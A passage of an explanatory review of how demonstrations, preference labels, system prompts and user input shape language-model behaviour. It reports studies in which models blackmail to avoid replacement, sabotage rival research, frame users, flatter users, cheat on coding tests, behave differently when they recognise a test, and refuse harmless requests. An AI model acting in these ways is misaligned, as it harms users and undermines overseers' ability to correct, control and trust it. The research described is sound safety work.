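The demonstrations made up only about 0.1% of the SFT data but had a clear effect. The further gain from the preference pairs could be due to chance (*p* = 0.166). The scholars often disagreed about individual prompts. The demonstrations also lengthened the average answer from 152 words to 340, and the extra length may have won some of the votes.

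The comparison also puts the preference labels at a disadvantage. Every prompt in the preference data had already appeared in the demonstrations, and in 91% of the pairs an expert had written the preferred answer. The model had therefore already trained on much of the information in the labels before it was trained on them. Without a model trained on the preference pairs but not the demonstrations, we can't tell how much the labels would have added on their own.

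The pattern also appears in a much larger system. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* tested versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had received SFT after pretraining but no later training. Their results closely matched those of the production models on tests of alignment dilemmas, unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating on a coding task. The researchers had not expected this, and they limit the claim to Gemini.

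### Labels that arrive inside demonstrations

These studies show when a behaviour enters a model's weights, but the human input behind it may have come much earlier. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. The neutrality that Llama learned from these demonstrations may therefore come partly from the labels people provided to train GPT-3.5. Any such contribution would remain even if Llama skipped its own preference training.

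Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* shows that a model's behavior depends strongly on who wrote its demonstrations. The researchers took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and trained copies of the Gemini 3 Flash base model on different sets of answers to them. When the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model blackmailed people in a contrived test and often doubted that the year was 2026. Both behaviors largely disappeared when the researchers used the original Olmo answers, which other models had written.

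The blackmail went away when the researchers replaced a small share of Gemini's answers, those to the 540 prompts that involved role-play, with Olmo's. Dropping those prompts altogether had almost no effect, perhaps because Gemini's remaining answers implied the same character or contained milder versions of the habit. Rosser and Lee likewise found that filtering rarely removed a behaviour from OLMo-3. Demonstrations don't explain every trait, since the trained model's expressions of distress hardly depended on which model had written the answers.

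Preference training may still affect traits that the opinion surveys don't measure. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found that post-training suppressed persona traits mainly during DPO, the preference-training stage. A model could keep the opinions it learned from demonstrations while preference training made certain traits less likely to show.

### Who supplies the labels now?

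AI models now supply many of the labels. Anthropic introduced the best-known method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. A model drafts an answer to a harmful request, criticises the draft against a written principle and revises it. Developers then fine-tune the model on the revisions. Next, the model compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices replace human labels for harmlessness. People wrote the principles and, in the original version, also supplied the labels for helpfulness.

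AI labels can agree with people's judgments about as well as people agree with one another. In the LIMA study, crowd workers agreed with each other 82% of the time and with GPT-4 78% of the time. But AI judges have biases, including a preference for longer answers and for their own writing. Lyu and Rahmani (2026) also found, in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, that a written principle leaves much undecided.

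Lyu and Rahmani built a labelling method whose steps people can inspect. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model answers fixed questions about each prompt and response, such as whether the user wants step-by-step instructions and whether the response refuses. Eight handwritten rules turn these answers into a verdict, and a fixed ranking of verdicts determines which response is preferred. For example, a helpful answer ranks above a justified refusal, and a harmful answer ranks last. They also had the same Llama model judge the responses directly, using short descriptions of the same rules.

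The two methods picked opposite winners in 93 of 443 pairs. Lyu and Rahmani then trained a Gemma model five times on each set of labels. The model refused 40.5% of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones when trained on the rule-based labels, and 45.6% when trained on the judge's labels. It refused about 85% of toxic prompts with either set. The experiment shows that changing the labeling procedure can reverse about a fifth of the labels, even with the same AI model and much the same policy. It doesn't show which method is better, because the pairs came from a selection made for the rule-based method.

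They also compared Llama's answers about 200 prompts with those of six human raters. Llama wrongly reported a request for step-by-step instructions 43 times and never missed a real one. Such false reports make the rules more likely to favour refusal. Llama also failed to label eight prompts, all of them among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm. It replied to these with a refusal or a message of support, which might suit a conversation but doesn't provide the label the dataset needs. With AI labelling, people judge fewer individual answers, but they still choose the questions, write the rules, set the ranking and look for gaps like this one.

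### When labels reward flattery

Human labels also have faults, and the best-studied is that they can reward sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed human preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. In the worked example above, a 55% preference for type A answers raised their share from 20% to 65%. If type A is flattery, labellers who only slightly favour it could produce a model that flatters most of the time.

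OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update within days. The following month, it said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

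Users rated single answers, and an agreeable answer can be pleasant to read even when it does harm later, so their ratings could reward sycophancy without anyone asking for it. The results of OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead based on the other results.

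## What did Anthropic find when it traced Claude's blackmail to its sources?

Most of the attribution experiments so far used small open models, but Anthropic has published a similar investigation of models it sells. In May 2025, it reported that Claude Opus 4 would often resort to blackmail in a contrived test, a failure that drew wide attention. A year later, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) described how the company had looked for the cause and trained the behaviour out.

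### The honeypot test

A honeypot is a staged scenario that gives a model a tempting opportunity to do something seriously wrong. In this one, the model works as an assistant at a fictional company and reads emails implying that another AI will soon replace it and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. The system prompt tells it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair, and did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new AI as more capable and with the same values.

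Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave Opus 4 only two options, blackmail or accepting replacement. When the model had other ways to argue for its survival, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, it strongly preferred them. The 84% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often the model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

The company later added two more kinds of scenario, one where the model can sabotage a competing AI's research and another where it can frame a user for serious crimes. Models from other developers also misbehaved in these tests.

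### Three explanations

Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible causes of the blackmail. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Training on abilities such as coding might have caused it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave.

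Anthropic thinks gaps in Claude 4's safety training were largely responsible. Nearly all of that training consisted of chat conversations without tools, whereas in the honeypots the model has to act by itself. In Anthropic's view, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaves as an AI in such a story usually would.

In the research-sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI was given a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. Its safety training seems to have attached partly to the Claude character, as the persona selection account would predict. But it still misbehaved fairly often when it was called Claude, so detachment from that character can't fully explain the behavior.

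If the problem was a gap in coverage, broader training should help. Most of the harmlessness exercises in Anthropic's reinforcement learning contained a harmful request and little or no system prompt. The researchers kept the requests but added longer, more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools the model never needed. Models trained with these additions improved somewhat faster on the honeypots.

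Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version of the study, describes a test of whether post-training had encouraged the blackmail. The researchers ran a scaled-down version of post-training on a small model, mostly with alignment data. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell slightly and soon levelled off. If this training had rewarded blackmail, the rate should have risen.

### Turning an instruction into training data

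The researchers first tried training on scenarios much like the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of them, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The researchers then sampled responses and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which, according to an AI judge, the model had not taken the unethical option. Fine-tuning Sonnet 4 on these transcripts only reduced its average misaligned rate across the three kinds of honeypot from 22% to 15%. Filtering with Anthropic's post-training preference model worked even less well, probably because that model was a poor judge of behaviour in this setting.

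Next they added an instruction to the system prompt while the model generated its responses, then deleted it before training. The best version told the model to acknowledge uncertainty, work openly within established rules, oppose deception, argue against rules it found unjust, and leave the final decision to humans. This time the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger dataset. The results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the number of transcripts doesn't explain the difference.

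The model behaved well in both sets of transcripts but explained itself differently. In an example without the instruction, an AI that assesses damaged boats could sabotage a rival system. It spends most of its response on its goals and the rival's faults, then briefly rules out sabotage. In an example with the instruction, an AI could alter performance records. It works through its obligations, notes that altering them would be falsification, and plans to challenge the unfair criteria through proper channels. Both explanations were in the response itself because the researchers had switched off the model's separate reasoning.

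The method is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce without extra context what it would have written with it. Call the scenario *x*, the instruction *c* and the response *y*. The original model writes *y* with the instruction in view, but training minimises −log *π*(*y* | *x*), which leaves it out. The average loss is lowest when

*π*_new(*y* | *x*) = *π*_old(*y* | *x*, *c*, kept),

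where "kept" means that the response passed the filter. The instruction started as a runtime input, and its effect is now in the weights, where it no longer depends on an operator supplying it.

A little more algebra suggests why the plain transcripts taught so little. When a model trains on its own unfiltered responses, the average push on its weights is zero at the start:

Σ *π*(*y* | *x*) ∇log *π*(*y* | *x*) = ∇ Σ *π*(*y* | *x*) = ∇1 = 0,

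where the sums run over all possible responses. Any lesson has to come from the filter, which teaches little in scenarios where the model already behaves well. The instruction, by contrast, produces responses that the model would rarely have written unprompted. Luo and colleagues likewise found that new responses changed a model far more than deleting old ones.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the training data matter more than the actions. Their result is consistent with this, but the instruction that made the model give reasons also told it to defer to people and oppose deception. Responses that stated those commitments without justifying them might have worked just as well.

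They also tried the opposite instruction, telling the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. This instruction makes the model behave worse. When the researchers kept it in the training data, followed by very well-behaved responses, the misaligned rate fell by more. Presumably the model learned to behave well even when the system prompt encouraged it not to.

### Advice about other people's dilemmas

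Training on scenarios close to a test may improve a model's behaviour on that test but change little else. The researchers therefore built a second dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to take more drastic action without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, asks what caused an earlier automated blackout, and suggests ways to speed up human approval.

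3 million tokens of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like data. The model trained on advice also had the best overall misbehaviour score in a broader automated audit, where the test-like data had not helped.

To make this dataset, Claude derived scenarios from sections of its constitution, the document describing the character and values Anthropic wants it to have. It drafted and revised the user's message, then answered it under an instruction to follow the constitution. A fresh copy of Claude, given the relevant section, rewrote the answer. The researchers removed the two revision steps in turn.

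| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Average misaligned rate on honeypots |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour only (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, instruction added and then removed (about 30 million) | about 3% |
| The same method with more data (85 million) | about 1% |
| Ethical advice (3 million) | about 1% |
| Ethical advice, user's message not revised | 2% |
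| Ethical advice, answer not rewritten | 19% |

Without the rewritten answers, training on the advice was barely better than no extra training. The first drafts were presumably still written with an instruction, so an instruction alone may be enough when the training scenarios resemble the test but not when they are very different. The ablation also complicates the comparison between 3 million and 85 million tokens. Claude had edited the advice to fit its constitution, while the test-like responses were written with only an instruction, so the advice's advantage may come partly from the editing.

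Claude wrote nearly all the text in this dataset, but it depended on people to write the constitution and tell it which behaviour worried them. They also noticed that its simulated users sounded unnatural, introducing themselves by name and giving too much context. They chose Sonnet 4 to write the drafts because the more capable Opus 4 was more prone to the misconduct they were trying to remove. It isn't clear that anyone would have made that choice if Opus 4 had been in charge of its own correction.

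### Documents, stories and the fallback to pretraining

If the behaviour reflects what pretraining taught the model to expect of AI characters, training on stories about better-behaved AIs should change it. The researchers prompted a base model to write stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, without asking for anything about blackmail. They trained another base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, then fine-tuned it on generic conversations. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less on the honeypots than a model that had only the fine-tuning.

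A larger collection added documents about the constitution, in formats such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. The best mixture of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the rate was still falling when the collection reached 350 million tokens. These rates cover only blackmail and start from a lightly trained model, so they aren't comparable with the 22% above.

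About 12,000 of the stories showed characters with good mental health, who set boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the characters' mental health matters or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have the same effect.

In these experiments, models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less. This is encouraging, because a model could memorise a constitution without acting on it. But both results improved with more documents, so the correlation doesn't show that better recall reduced blackmail. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. Even Claude Opus 4.5 does this, which suggests that training hasn't fully led the model to treat Claude's views as its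 own.

The experiments show that training on documents can reduce blackmail. They are weaker evidence that stories about dangerous AI caused it, because a remedy can work without undoing the original cause. Nobody removed science fiction from Claude's pretraining data to see whether the blackmail went away. As in OpenAI's experiment, the comparison model received no training on neutral documents, so some of the reduction could come from the additional training itself rather than the documents' content.

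The researchers also checked whether the gains would last through reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a small model. One had only generic fine-tuning. The other three had also trained on constitution documents, and two of those had better fine-tuning data as well. All four then went through reinforcement learning on harmlessness exercises. The versions that started out better aligned remained so, and combining the documents with reinforcement learning produced a better model than reinforcement learning alone.

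Kutasov and colleagues take this as evidence against both rival explanations. It is weak evidence against the capability training explanation, because exercises that reward harmlessness are unlikely to reveal damage done by exercises that reward working code. OpenAI used reasoning tasks for its reinforcement learning instead, and found no consistent benefit from aligned documents in agentic tests. Anthropic's researchers don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

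The 65% starting rate is somewhat better evidence, because that model blackmailed people in most runs without having been through any reinforcement learning of its own. But its fine-tuning conversations came from a production reinforcement learning run, so a Claude model had presumably written the answers. Google DeepMind found that Gemini's answers to ordinary prompts could pass on a tendency to blackmail, and something similar may have happened here. The fallback to pretraining is the most plausible of the three explanations, but the study doesn't rule out a contribution from capability training.

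### What a perfect score means

According to Anthropic, by May 2026 every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on the blackmail test, where Opus 4 had blackmailed in up to 96% of runs. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had trained on scenarios similar to the test, but later models had not.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports two deceptive actions in about 52,000 prompts. It also shows how much such a result can depend on whether the model recognises the test. Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in a set of 100 scenarios much like those in its training, but in more than 80% of them it remarked that it was being tested. When the researchers suppressed internal directions associated with fiction or testing, the model misbehaved in up to 8–9% of scenarios, depending on the direction, which is close to the 11% for Sonnet 4. Suppressing random directions caused no misbehaviour.

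Recognising the test may account for much of the improvement on those scenarios, but it explains less elsewhere. With the same treatment, Sonnet 4.5 sabotaged research in a few percent of runs, compared with over 40% for an unmodified Sonnet 4, and it never framed anyone for crimes. Kutasov and colleagues add that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

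Haiku 4.5's perfect score deserves even less weight. Anthropic did not publish full results for these scenarios when it released the model in October 2025. Haiku 4.5 had often said it was being tested, so the company did not trust that the model would behave the same way in a real situation.

Opus 4.5 is a better case. Anthropic never trained it on anything resembling a honeypot and used examples of users' dilemmas instead. It still mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did, perhaps because other training had taught it to consider the motives behind a prompt. But suppressing its awareness of being tested raised its blackmail rate only slightly and left the other two scores unchanged. Even so, Anthropic no longer treats these scenarios as its main evidence about this kind of misconduct.

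The published scenarios may now be too familiar to be useful. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested whether a prompt that structures a model's ethical reasoning would reduce harmful actions in two of them. Models from several companies clearly refused to leak secrets to a competitor, with or without the prompt. In the blackmail scenario, they either refused or ran out of space while apparently refusing. The experiment couldn't measure the prompt's effect because there was no harmful behaviour to reduce. Measuring it would require harder and less public scenarios.

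Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that it found the cause of the blackmail and fixed it, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments without access to Claude's base models. The company acknowledges that its tests cover a limited range of misconduct, and it has separately reported unintended actions by Claude in tests and internal use. It ran the controlled comparisons on its small and medium-sized models. For Opus 4.5, it changed the documents, demonstrations, reinforcement learning exercises and rewards together, so the model's perfect score can't be attributed to any one of them.

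## How much does the system prompt supply?

The system prompt is the easiest human-supplied input to add or remove. Researchers can test what a prompt does without post-training by giving it to a base model. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* with URIAL, a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens. It first describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then gives three example questions with answers. In one, a user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer sympathises, explains what is wrong with the idea and makes constructive suggestions.

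ChatGPT graded the safety of answers to 200 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5. The base version of Llama 2 70B scored 1.50 when given only a template containing the question. With the URIAL prompt it scored 4.96, compared with 5.00 for the chat version, which Meta had trained with human feedback. Llama 2 7B's score rose from 1.57 to 4.29 with URIAL, and to 4.97 when the prompt had eight examples, including a second one about safety.

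So a prompt can get safe answers to direct requests from a model with no post-training. But Lin and colleagues adapted the prompt's description from Llama-2-chat's system prompt and styled its example answers after those of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Some of what people had taught those models probably reached the base models through the examples.

Later tests were less favourable to URIAL. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, compared nine base models using URIAL with their fine-tuned versions on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of 10. Every fine-tuned version had a higher average score than its base model. GPT-4's base model scored 7.96 on the first turn but only 5.04 on the second, while the released GPT-4 scored about 9 on both. URIAL's examples all stop after one exchange, and adding a second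 exchange helped somewhat. Removing examples from the prompt lowered the first-turn score, while removing the written rules made no clear difference. MT-Bench measures helpfulness, so the rules may still matter for safety.

### A prompt in place of safety training

Operators normally write prompts for models that have had post-training. A student experiment for a Harvard course on AI safety compared two such models with 8 billion parameters, both derived from DeepSeek-R1. One had little safety training, while the other, RealSafe-R1, had a lot. The student wrote three system prompts (one with a few sentences, one with eight principles and one with thirty lines of rules) and tried every combination, including no prompt.

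Every prompt made the first model refuse toxic requests much more often, and suitable ones brought its refusal rate to within 5% of RealSafe's. It also refused about half as many harmless requests as RealSafe on a difficult set, and a fifth to a tenth as many on an easier one. RealSafe refused 98% to 100% of the difficult harmless requests, and no prompt changed that rate much. Neither principles nor rules worked consistently better.

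A good prompt did about as well as this safety training, and arguably better. But RealSafe is a weak comparison because it refuses nearly everything difficult, and so refuses most toxic requests too. The two models also had different base models, and the student ran each condition only three times. None of the requests tried to talk the model out of its instructions, and we expect prompts to be weaker than training against requests that do.

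### How far a prompt can push a model

A much larger experiment seems at first to show that the prompt matters far more than the model. In July 2026 Bućan and colleagues published results for seven commercial models, each tested with 12 ideological personas in the system prompt and also with no persona. Each model answered 70 political questions ten times in each condition, giving 63,700 responses. The persona explained 88% of the variance on the economic axis and 93% on the social axis, while the choice of model explained 2.5% and 0.7%.

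Even with a perfectly representative set of personas, these shares would measure how far someone can steer a model rather than how much of its usual behaviour the prompt supplies. If a model adopted whatever politics its system prompt described, the persona would explain nearly all the variance in this experiment. But if the model's operator never mentioned politics, the prompt would contribute nothing to the political answers users get.

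Without a persona, all seven real models were on the progressive side of the social axis, and six were also on the economic left. Those positions came mostly from training, although the baseline prompt, which set the answer format, may have influenced them somewhat. The models adopt personas readily partly because post-training teaches them to follow system prompts. A political position is not in itself good or bad behaviour, so the 88% and 93% can't be shares of the models' alignment.

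The experiment is more useful as a measure of what an operator could change. A neutral persona of the same length moved DeepSeek's model by 4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with an average of 38 for the four most extreme personas, so the prompt's content caused the shift, not its length. The models also responded differently to the same personas. This interaction explained another 8% and 5% of the variance, well above the share explained by differences in the models' average positions.

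But prompts could not move the models to every political position. When Bućan and colleagues asked for combinations such as left-wing economics with traditional social views, the positions each model reached covered between 11% and 33% of the political map. They argue that an operator can easily move a model's default position, but that widening its range would take further training or a change to its internals. Another explanation is that the questionnaire links the economic and social axes, which would make some combinations hard for any respondent to express.

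### The task is also a context

The kind of text a model is writing can change its choices, even when the prompt doesn't tell it to be someone else. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of options in five settings. In four of them, the model chose while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In the fifth, it got only the question.

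In one experiment, the models compared countries on traits such as "vibes", democracy and life expectancy. Each of 300 tests compared one model's answers about one trait in two settings, and the answers shifted significantly in 37% of the tests. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figure was also 37%, compared with 10% when the researchers only reworded the question and 5% when they changed how randomly the model picked its words.

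In a second experiment, the models had to choose between 50 outcomes, such as a life saved, a sum of money or a nuclear war. The broad order was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings, but finer judgements were less stable. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other three settings.

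Trhlik and colleagues also calculated how much of one outcome a model would trade for another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. This ratio probably overstates the effect of the setting, because the highest and lowest of five noisy estimates would differ even if the setting had no effect. The average shift between two settings was smaller, at 1.55-fold.

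The models' preferences may not have changed at all. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what a Reddit user would choose, and the experiment can't distinguish this from a change in what the model itself favours. For anyone planning to remove a prompt, the more important result is that all five models favoured richer countries more when asked the bare question than they did on average across the five settings, so the bare question was not a neutral midpoint. Removing the system prompt puts a model in another context, and its behaviour there is no better a guide to what training alone produced than its behaviour in other contexts.

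### When Grok's instructions changed

Two incidents in 2025 show how changing a model's instructions can affect its behaviour in public use. On 14 May, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts and to monitor the bot around the clock.

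On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. Four days later, xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot and said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. The update had been active for 16 hours. xAI ran ablations on the instructions and identified three as responsible: to be blunt and not fear offending the politically correct, to match the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, the instruction about tone led Grok to echo hateful posts in the same thread.

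If xAI's account is right, these incidents are unusually direct natural experiments, because the instructions changed while the weights stayed the same. But xAI didn't publish the results of its ablations, and a company may find it easier to blame a few lines of text than its model. Other things also changed around the July incident. A few days before it, xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, then deleted that line on 8 July. Once the first offensive posts spread, many users also tried to provoke more.

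A later experiment suggests that the weights matter even when a prompt sets off the behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1 with a system prompt containing the first two of the instructions xAI had blamed. The ordinary model gave no misaligned answers. Copies fine-tuned on insecure code gave them at especially high rates, although they seemed largely aligned without a system prompt. The test used short questions with no hateful thread to imitate, so it doesn't recreate what happened on X. Still, the effect of the instructions depended on the weights, and the July change to Grok's instructions can't fully explain why Grok responded as it did.

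### When a model loses track of its rules

A prompt can also fail because the model doesn't follow it. Software does not force a model to give the system prompt priority, so the model has to learn this in training. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models do this by adding between 1 and 20 simple rules to the system prompt of an adventure game. Each rule told the model to output certain text under certain conditions. GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and two other models followed a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates fell towards zero as the number of rules grew. The users were not trying to break the rules, and the conversations were short.

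Even a small failure rate per rule matters more as a system prompt adds rules. If a model follows each rule 95% of the time and its failures are independent, it follows all of five rules 77% of the time and all of twenty rules 36% of the time. Mu and colleagues gathered real system prompts from two public collections of custom assistants and found an average of 5.1 rules per prompt.

These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones can very likely follow more rules. Mu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on realistic examples made models follow system prompts considerably better. Some of a prompt's benefit therefore depends on earlier training, and the same prompt could have much less effect on a model without that training.

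### Behaviour tied to a training prompt

Operators add system prompts after training, but developers also use them during training, and these can affect how the model behaves later without them. Anthropic's researchers made Claude's good behaviour less dependent on an instruction by deleting it from the training data before training. Inoculation prompting instead keeps an instruction to behave badly in the training data, so that the model won't behave badly when the instruction is absent.

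In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it afterwards, the model still often used capitals but answered in English. The method also reduces emergent misalignment. A model trained with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in its prompt could learn to write insecure code while becoming much less misaligned elsewhere than it would have without that prompt.

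The likely reason is that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising. The usual training loss pushes the model towards a token in proportion to one minus the token's probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1% chance of beginning an answer in Spanish by default and a 90% chance when told to speak Spanish. The push towards Spanish starts at 0.99 without the instruction but only 0.10 with it, so training puts much less pressure on the model's general habits.

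A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), came from Anthropic's Fellows Program and applied the method to problems such as cheating on coding tests. It found that an instruction suppresses a behaviour better if it elicits that behaviour strongly before training. Developers can therefore compare instructions without a training run for each.

However, other prompts can often still elicit the unwanted behaviour. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on five kinds of harmful advice, each time with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The resulting models gave misaligned answers an average of 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt.

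That prompt openly asks for malice, so a high rate is not very surprising. Innocent prompts are better evidence. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 models inoculated in the same way and trained on insecure code also gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Another set of models was inoculated against adopting Hitler's persona with an instruction to take on unexpected characters when role-playing. These models sometimes called themselves Hitler even when told never to adopt such characters. The results varied widely between training runs.

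The wording of a prompt therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will bring the behaviour back. Kwon and colleagues predicted this better by comparing the model's internal activations under each prompt with its activations on the training examples. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the misaligned rate, compared with 0.67 for text similarity. Using an invented word doesn't confine the behaviour to the intended prompts either. O'Brien and colleagues used a made-up token to mark the mode in which misbehaviour was allowed, and found that their models often misbehaved when a prompt replaced the token with English synonyms or told them they were not in that mode.

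These findings also qualify an earlier explanation of emergent misalignment. Training a model on insecure code causes less misalignment if the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, supposedly because writing it on request is poor evidence of malice. But when Dubiński and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 models trained on such examples, the models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt resembled those requests, and almost never when asked ordinary questions. Part of the apparent benefit of including the requests came from testing the models in a context unlike their training.

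Riché and Warncke (2026), who both worked on the original study with Tan, argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that the same problem affects the evidence for inoculation as a whole. They point out that any fixed text in the training prompts can become a cue, so that the model shows what it learned mainly when the cue is present. They call this conditionalization. In one experiment, they trained a model to answer playfully and in French, with an instruction to be playful in every training prompt. Without the instruction, the model lost much of its French as well as its playfulness, although the instruction had nothing to do with French.

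Rewording the instruction in thousands of ways brought back most of the French. In most of the researchers' other experiments, though, rewording also brought back much of the bad behaviour, and with insecure code it eliminated the benefit of inoculation. Training with one ordinary system prompt and testing with another was enough to reduce emergent misalignment. The researchers ran each condition only once and can't say how much of the usual effect comes from conditionalization. They still think that inoculation, when it works well, mainly acts on the unwanted behaviour.

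*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* gives some support to that view. In three 6.9-billion-parameter models, strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and prompts that elicited the behaviour worked better than placebo prompts. Some of the protection remained when the researchers included the inoculation prompt in testing. If the models had merely learned to misbehave only when given the prompt, we would expect it to bring the misbehaviour back.

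Good behaviour can presumably become tied to a prompt too, as the French did. If a developer always trains a model to be careful under the same system prompt, the model may be less careful when an operator writes a different one. Testing with the original prompt would not reveal this, and testing with an empty prompt might underestimate what the model had learned. Varying the system prompts during training is an obvious precaution, and Anthropic's experience with more varied prompts in its harmlessness exercises suggests that it helps somewhat.

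### What holds with an empty prompt

Refusal of plainly harmful requests seems to hold up best without a system prompt, at least in models trained to refuse. In Anthropic's tests without a system prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 still responded harmlessly to nearly all single harmful requests, but its handling of long conversations about self-harm depended much more on the prompt. The prompt may matter most where training has left a known weakness. In base models, by contrast, even simple refusals mostly disappear without a prompt. Adding a prompt doesn't always help, though. In the small models that Tice and colleagues trained on ordinary text, the prompt "You are an AI assistant" made misaligned choices more common.

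Broad priorities, such as valuing a life over a sum of money, also seem fairly stable, but close comparisons between similar outcomes are not. An operator can easily remove a model's political reserve. With no persona, the models tested by Bućan and colleagues chose the neutral answer an average of 38% of the time, with rates from 6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 82% for Qwen3.6 Max Preview. Under the most radical left-wing economic persona, the average fell to 2%.

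Good results with an empty prompt can also hide serious problems. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary, well-behaved conversations. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time without a system prompt, but 25% of the time when the system prompt only asked it to format its answer as a Python string. Training on the good conversations after the insecure code worked far better than mixing the two. After 10,000 such conversations, the rate with the formatting prompt was only 0.4%, though this was still about ten times the rate without a system prompt.

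## What do people supply during a conversation or task?

An operator writes a system prompt once, but a user keeps adding text while the model works, and much of that text's effect is unintended. A request for a spreadsheet formula gives the model a purpose and reminds it that it is an assistant. If the formula fails, the user says so. Before an agent overwrites a file, the user may have to approve the change. Each of these contributions needs to be tested in a separate experiment.

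| What the user supplies | Experiment that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| A clear purpose | Keep the model, partner and number of turns the same, with and without a stated task |
| Corrections | Replay a run up to the correction, then continue with the correction, with a message that only says "go on", or with no message |
| Approval of risky steps | Keep the agent, tools and task the same, and have a person, an AI model or nobody approve the step |
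| Reminders that the model is an assistant | Insert an ordinary request at a random point in a long conversation, and compare it with another message of the same length |

Researchers have come fairly close to the first experiment. Evidence on the other three mostly comes from studies that changed several things at once.

### A purpose

For its Claude 4 system card (2025), Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and told them little except that they could do as they liked. In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations were about cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit phrases, strings of emoji or blank space. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual part. The later stages therefore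 depended partly on a set-up that kept the copies talking.

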